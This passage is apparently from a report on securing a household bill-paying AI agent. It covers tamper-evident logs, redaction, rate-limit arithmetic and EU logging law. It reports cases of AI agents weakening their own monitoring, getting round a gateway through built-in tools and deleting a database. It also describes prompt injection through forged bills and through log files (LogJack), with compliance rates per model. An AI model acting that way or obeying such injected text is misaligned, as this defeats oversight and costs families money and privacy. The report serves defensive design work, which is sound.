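| Payee's account | Ends in 2215 | Ends in 4471 |
| Source of the account number | The family's record | A biller's message |
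| Matches the family's record | Yes | No |

A log with only the tool, name, amount and result would show two identical payments. Adding the account number would show that they differ, but a parent would have to remember the plumber's number to see that anything was wrong. If the log also recorded where the account number came from and whether it matched the family's record, a program could search for every payment to an account that came from outside text and isn't on record, and send an alert about each one.

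Anthropic's warning therefore applies to a log of calls, but less to one that also records sources. Still, a wrapper that has this information beforehand could refuse the payment, so the extra fields help most when the owner has chosen not to block such calls or a person has approved one by mistake.

An attack can also leave no sign in the extra fields. Suppose the attacker phones the family, pretends to be the plumber and persuades a parent to change the account number in the family's record. The wrapper would then log a payment to a recorded account, and every field would look as normal as it did in March.

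To find this payment, the family has to compare what it paid with original bills obtained directly from the billers, for example on paper or from a biller's website. Checking against the bills that the agent read would not reveal the payment, because it matches the forged bill.

If the attacker had added a false message to a genuine bill, the original bill would list the account ending in 2215, but the payment would have gone to a different account. If the whole bill was false, the payment would have no original bill to match. Each bill should also be checked against the payments. A genuine bill that the plumber says is still unpaid would show that money meant for him went elsewhere, and this check would also reveal an electricity bill that was paid twice.

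Checking a dozen bills a month this way might take a parent 15 minutes, but the money may be gone by then. The method also doesn't work for most emails. A report to the accountant, for example, has no original to compare it with, so a parent has to read it and judge whether the clinic payment belonged in it.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can remove the evidence of what it did, with or without bad intent. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in other countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases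 in which real agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

The log should therefore be on a machine or in an account for which the agent has no credentials, as in Kodathala's design. The household wrapper can add entries to the log, but the agent has no command to change or delete them.

Somebody who breaks into that machine could still alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable:

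1. When the wrapper writes an entry, it includes the fingerprint of the previous entry.
2. It then computes a fingerprint of the whole new entry, which the next entry will include. If anybody later edits or removes an entry in the middle, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it.
3. At regular intervals, the wrapper sends the latest fingerprint to a place that the log's keeper can't change, such as a parent's separate email account.

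Without the last step, an intruder could rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain that passes every check. They could also delete the most recent entries, because the shortened chain would still be consistent.

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would detect entries that were false when written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's runtime, then made the runtime omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

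Records can be incomplete without any tampering. One widely used runtime, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the runtime prompted it to retry and saved neither the original reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful readers could spot altered records. Their best model reader noticed about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Another noticed 85% but flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Comparing each record with a second one, kept by a separate program outside the runtime, worked far better. On one set of runs, this found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could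 check without trusting the runtime.

The household's bank already keeps a second record, so a parent can download the statement directly from the bank and compare it with the wrapper's log. A payment that appears only on the statement means the log lost an entry or someone used the bank login without going through the wrapper. For emails, the mail provider's sent folder can serve the same purpose.

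This comparison differs from matching payments against bills because the bank statement would confirm that $210 went to the account ending in 4471, but not that the plumber should have received it. Zhao also notes that this kind of evidence can disprove a claim more easily than support it. A single bad payment would disprove the claim that the agent paid only recorded billers. To support the claim, the family would need evidence that it had seen every payment, and the agent's own log can't provide that.

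The wrapper's log is also complete only if every action passes through the wrapper. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have contained no record of it.

### Secrets in the log

A log that stored every result in full would soon hold the family's entire bank history, including every visit to the cancer clinic. It would keep this information in one place for years after the agent's conversations had ended. *Authorization Architectures* calls a complete log a high-value target because it may contain the task, the personal data the agent retrieved and details of its credentials.

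The simplest way to redact a sensitive value is to leave it out of the log. The wrapper never needs to log a password or an access token, only the name of the credential it used. For "transactions", it can log the dates and categories the agent requested, plus a fingerprint of the response.

Fingerprints don't hide short values well. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so a thief could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. The wrapper can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and storing the key separately from the log.

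Some details have to remain readable. The family needs the full account number to recover a payment and the biller's message to find out what misled the agent. The wrapper can encrypt both and store them apart from the main log, which then contains only a reference and a fingerprint for each.

Access rules matter as much as redaction. The agent that pays the bills has no reason to read the log. Either parent may need to see the payments, but Anna might reasonably want only her own key to open the details of her counselling sessions. The family should also decide how long to keep the records. Ten years of grocery purchases would mainly help someone who stole the log, whereas keeping records for several months allows time to dispute a payment.

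Deleting old entries from a log would break its hash chain. In Kodathala's system, the operator instead clears an entry's encrypted contents and leaves the entry in place, so the chain still passes its check. A wrapper can do the same if each link covers a hash of the contents rather than the contents themselves.

### Attacks through the log

Companies increasingly use agents to read logs, for example to find out why a website has crashed. This gives outsiders another way to put text in front of an agent, because software usually copies a user's input into the log when that input causes an error.

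*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how agents respond to 42 texts placed in realistic records on Amazon's cloud service, including error logs, incident reports and software build output. Ten were harmless controls. The other 32 contained injected commands, and six of these would have run the attacker's code. Many imitated the instructions that engineers leave for each other, such as a fix that cited the number of an official procedure.

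Each agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. Shah tried eight models with three sets of instructions and repeated every case five times. The "active" instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" ones required it to report its findings without fixing anything, and a third set required it to carry out any fix it identified. The table shows how often an agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the attacker's.

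| Model | Active instructions | Passive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models have replaced most of these models since the test in April 2026, so the rates don't describe today's best agents, but the failures are still informative. GPT-4o resisted one crude injection in all five trials, but in all five trials of another case it followed a command that cited a procedure number. Devstral justified running an injected command by writing that the log documented the solution. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and then ran the rest.

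Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an attacker's exact command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. Some models also issued dangerous commands when no attacker was involved. Llama did so in 44% of trials with the harmless controls, some of which described repairs that engineers had already finished.

Google's injection filter caught none of the 32 texts, and Microsoft's caught one. They detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format, which suggests that timestamps and error codes made the commands look like ordinary technical material.

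Shah recommends giving such agents only the tools they need. He argues that an agent limited to reading logs and describing systems can't change permissions or run an attacker's code, whatever the log contains. LogJack didn't test this directly, because the tools for running commands stayed available throughout, even with the passive instructions, but an agent without those tools couldn't have run any command.

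With read-only tools, the agent can do damage only through what it tells people. It could still recommend the attacker's command as a fix, and an engineer might run it.

The household log has the same weakness if it stores billers' messages. Suppose a parent asks an agent why the family paid the plumber twice, and the agent reads the forged message in the log. If that agent can also call "pay", the attacker gets another chance to trigger a payment. The parent should use a separate agent that can read the log but can't make payments or send emails. The wrapper should also withhold the text of outsiders' messages unless the parent asks for it.

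### What isolation hides

A sandbox or virtual machine can make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to companies, their security teams found that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single process.

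Anthropic responded by letting administrators export Cowork's event logs. It concedes that retrieving logs afterwards differs from live monitoring, and advises other developers to plan early for this objection. A company can use an export to find the cause of a leak, but may get it too late to stop the leak.

The household loses less, because the agent's four commands all pass through the wrapper, which runs outside the agent's sandbox and can log each call immediately. If the wrapper has its own sandbox, that sandbox has to allow one more outgoing connection so that the wrapper can send entries to the separate log. The parents still couldn't see what a program inside either sandbox does between calls. That matters little while the agent can't run code, but it would matter a great deal if an attacker found a way to run it.

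### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after it goes on sale. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

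These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Union set these dates in an amending regulation adopted in July 2026. Most systems already on the market by the date that applies to them will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

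The Act specifies what logging should achieve but leaves most of the design open. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not state which records would settle a particular question, such as whether a person approved every payment. A company could therefore keep logs for the required six months and still be unable to tell a forged payee from a real one.

The family probably has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

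## What harm do rate limits cap?

An alert reaches the family only after a payment has gone out, and the agent may make many more before anyone reacts. A rate limit restricts what the agent can do in that time by capping the number of calls, or the amount of money or data, allowed in a given period.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the non-profit OWASP, defines "excessive agency" as a weakness that lets a language model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. The entry first lists measures that can prevent such damage, including removing functions the agent doesn't need and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. It lists monitoring and rate limits separately, as measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". Rate limits give people a better chance of noticing harmful actions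 before the damage becomes serious, because fewer can happen in a given period.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send email. A hostile message gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A read-only plugin would prevent this, as would requiring the user to press "send". A rate limit on sending would only reduce the number of messages sent.

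### The most an agent can spend before someone stops it

Engineers often build a rate limit as a token bucket, where each token is a permit to make one call, not a piece of text. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at a steady rate r. When it is empty, the wrapper refuses calls. An agent can therefore make up to b calls at once after a long enough pause, but its average rate over time can't exceed r.

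In any period of length T, the agent can use at most the b tokens that were in the bucket at the start and the rT tokens that arrive during the period:

number of calls ≤ b + rT

If each call can cost at most v, and someone stops the harm a time D after it began, this also limits the loss:

loss ≤ v(b + rD)

For the household agent, v is $500. Suppose the bucket holds 3 tokens and refills at 3 a day, and the parents stop the agent after two days. The agent can make at most 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 payments, which come to $4,500.

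A limit of one call a second might protect a bank's server from overload, but it would still allow 3,600 payments an hour, or $1.8 million at $500 each. A family's account holding $3,240 would run out at the seventh payment, within seconds.

With the bucket, the agent could make three payments at once and then one every eight hours, so emptying the same account would take 32 hours. If the parents took two days to react, the account would already be empty. But if an alert about the first payment led them to stop the agent within eight hours, they would lose only $1,500.

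Faster detection lowers only part of the bound. If D falls from two days to one, the maximum falls from nine payments to six. Even an immediate response can't rule out the loss of the first $1,500, because the agent can spend a full bucket before a person has time to read an alert. To reduce that amount, the owner has to lower the limit per payment or the bucket's capacity.

### A weekly cap that resets at midnight

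Over a week, the same bucket would allow 24 payments, or $12,000. The family could add a cap of $1,000 a week, but how well this works depends on how the wrapper defines a week.

With a fixed window, the wrapper adds up payments from Monday to Sunday, then resets to zero. With a sliding window, it adds up the payments made in the seven days before each new payment. The table compares the two for an agent that starts paying an attacker late on a Sunday, if the family has paid nothing else that week.

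| Attempted payment | Fixed window, resets at midnight on Sunday | Sliding window of seven days |
|---|---|---|
| $500, Sunday 22:00 | Allowed, total $500 | Allowed, total $500 |
| $500, Sunday 22:01 | Allowed, total $1,000 | Allowed, total $1,000 |
| $500, Monday 00:01 | Allowed, total $500 | Refused |
| $500, Monday 06:01 | Allowed, total $1,000 | Refused |

The fixed window lets through $2,000, twice the cap, in about eight hours. The token bucket slows this by delaying the fourth payment until the morning. The sliding window never allows more than $1,000 in any seven days, so it lowers the worst loss over two days from $4,500 to $1,000. To apply the sliding window, the wrapper needs the time and amount of every recent payment, which the log already contains.

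### Counting money, rows and recipients

Counting calls limits the loss from "pay" only because each payment has a maximum. The "transactions" command has no per-call maximum. If one call can return 10,000 rows, an agent limited to three calls a day can still read 30,000 rows, probably the family's entire bank history. Arcjet's *How to prevent a malicious tool call from hijacking your AI agent*, a guide from a company that sells rate-limiting software, recommends limiting reads as well as writes because attackers often get data out through bulk reads.

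| Command | What to count | What a count of calls would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "transactions" | Rows returned | One call that returns ten years of payments |
| "pay" | Dollars sent | The difference between a $15 payment and a $500 one |
| "report" | Recipients, and rows included | One email that goes to forty contacts |

A token bucket can limit dollars or rows instead of calls. If each token is worth one dollar, a $130 payment uses 130 tokens, and the agent can spend at most b + rD dollars in time D.

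OWASP has similarly changed its advice on computing costs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that limiting the number of requests is no longer sufficient under the new edition of the list, since an attacker can write a single request that triggers very expensive computation. The new edition recommends spending caps and circuit breakers that stop an agent automatically. It also moves excessive agency from sixth place to third.

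### One count for every route

The limit also has to apply to the tool calls themselves. Arcjet points out that a whole agent run may begin with one web request. A limit on incoming web requests would count that run as one request, even if the agent then called the same tool forty times.

Tools that can do the same kind of harm should share a budget. If the family's wrapper had two payment commands with separate budgets of $1,000, the agent could spend $2,000. Sessions should also share a budget, as should sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a task. If each session started with a full bucket of three payments, an agent running five sessions could make fifteen payments at once. The wrapper should therefore keep one count for the household and identify the household from its login, because an agent that supplied the name itself could get a fresh budget by changing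 it.

A shared count can fail when two agents act at the same moment. If one payment is left in the budget, both agents may check the count, see that one remains, and pay. Li and colleagues' ToolFence, which ties each permission to the user's request, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving a use in a single step. The monitor returns the use to the budget if it can verify that the call had no effect. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone establishes what happened. Keeping it reserved would also stop an agent from paying a bill twice when the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive.

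The owner also has to decide what happens when the limiter breaks down. By default, a direct call to Arcjet's check lets the action go ahead if the check itself fails. Arcjet considers this sensible for a search tool but wrong for a refund. The household wrapper should refuse to pay whenever it can't read the count, because otherwise an attacker who could disrupt the counter would face no limit.

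### ToolFence's test of a use budget

A ToolFence permission normally covers a fixed number of uses, unlike a token bucket, which refills. A permission for one payment works like a bucket that holds one token and never refills, so the loss from that permission can't exceed one payment, however long it takes anyone to notice.

Li and colleagues tested how much this adds to their other checks. They collected tool calls that the small model Qwen3-8B had proposed in AgentDojo's simulated bank and in memory-poisoning cases from Agent Security Bench, and added more legitimate and unauthorised calls. They then ran the full set through the monitor several times, switching on one more check each time. The table shows the share of unauthorised calls that the monitor admitted.

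| Checks in use | AgentDojo banking | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also the source of each argument | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0.0% |

On the banking tasks, the use budget cut wrongly admitted calls from 45.2% to 6.0%. But the researchers had added calls to the test, including replays that tried to reuse a permission after its uses had run out and calls that tried to use a permission at the wrong stage. The stage check and the use budget each stopped 33 calls in banking and 80 in the other benchmark. The matching counts suggest that the researchers added the two kinds of violation in pairs, and that nearly everything the budget stopped was a replay made for the test. The result is good evidence that the counter works, but it is little evidence of how often a real attacker would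 repeat a permitted call.

The use budget seems to have interfered little with legitimate work. The monitor accepted all 227 legitimate calls in the test. In a separate run without attacks, the agent completed 39.6% of the banking tasks with the budget and 41.7% without it.

### Limits on accumulated access

ToolFence exempts reading from its use budget, so the budget doesn't restrict how much an agent can learn over a task. Few other systems restrict this either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 review of 89 sources, rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. One was a limit on accumulated access, the total information an agent gets from individually permitted calls. Information-flow controls and provenance records partially met this requirement, and the other eight families didn't meet it at all. Every other requirement had at least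 one family that substantially met it.

The review also rated three example set-ups, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and found no limit on accumulated access in any of them. The ratings cover only the work the reviewers found, so an unpublished system may do better.

A cap on rows is a crude substitute for the review's requirement, which concerns what the task needs. Suppose the family asks whether its electricity has become more expensive over two years. The agent needs to read 24 monthly payments to the electricity company, but a cap that allows this would also allow it to read 24 payments to the cancer clinic instead. The cap would still keep a hijacked agent from collecting ten years of records in an afternoon.

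The wrapper can also use the row count to trigger a stricter rule. Arcjet regards judging sequences of calls in general as an unsolved problem, and suggests that owners list the few combinations that would be dangerous in their own system. One of its examples is a bulk read of customer records followed by a call to any tool that sends data out. The household wrapper could block emails to anyone outside the family once the agent has read more than 60 rows in a session. A monthly report to the accountant would probably require fewer rows than that, so the agent could still send it.

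### Setting a limit from normal use

Legitimate work often comes in bursts. If the family asks the agent to pay a dozen bills on the first of the month, a bucket of three payments that refills at three a day will delay the last of them by three days, and some may be late. The parents may then raise the limit until it no longer gets in their way, which could leave it too high to protect them.

The wrapper's log can help the family choose a better limit. Suppose it shows that they pay up to twelve bills a month, totaling no more than $950, and that most fall due together. They could then use a bucket that holds $900 and refills at $50 a day.

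| | Three payments, refilled at three a day | $900, refilled at $50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Most an attacker could take in two days | $4,500 | $1,000 |
| Time to pay twelve bills that total $950 | Three days | About one day |

The second bucket is better on both counts because it suits the family's many small bills. It also has time to refill before the next month. The agent could still pay a single $500 bill.

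An attacker could also use up the $900 budget with forged bills, leaving the electricity bill unpaid. The wrapper can prevent this by keeping one budget for billers on the family's record and a separate, smaller one for new accounts, even though a parent already has to approve payments to new accounts.

If the family sets the limit exactly at last year's busiest week, and next year's weeks resemble last year's, there is an even chance that some week next year will be busier and the wrapper will refuse a genuine bill. Rising prices make this more likely, so the family should leave some margin. It could also try the limit for a month without enforcing it, while the wrapper logs the payments it would have refused.

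In an unusual week, such as one with a large repair, a parent can raise the limit for a day. The agent must not be able to do this itself, so the wrapper should accept the change only from a parent's own phone or computer.

### Harm that stays under the limit

A rate limit gives little protection when one call can do all the damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one deletion request, so any limit that allowed a single call would have allowed the whole loss. For such an action, an owner has to remove the command, require approval or make the action reversible.

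A single leak can also do its harm without exceeding a rate limit. A limit of one email a day would still let through an email that tells the accountant about the clinic. A leaked password is worse, because the attacker can then log in to the bank directly and make payments that bypass the wrapper and all its limits.

Small thefts can continue for a long time. An attacker could send the family a bill for a $15 subscription every week and take $780 in a year. No payment would come near a limit, so the limits would neither block the payments nor draw attention to them. D in the formula is now a year instead of two days, and over that time the family's new bucket would allow up to $19,150 in payments. The family's own bills would use at most $11,400 of this, so an attacker could steal $7,750 without the wrapper refusing any payment.

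A lower limit wouldn't help much, since it has to allow the family's real bills and an attacker can always ask for less. The monthly comparison with billers' original bills works better because it would reduce D from a year to about a month.

An attacker can also spread the theft across many families. If 10,000 families each lose $20, the attacker collects $200,000 without exceeding the limits in any family's wrapper. A bank that handles many of those payments could notice that thousands of customers had started paying the same new account, but each wrapper has a record of only one family's payments.
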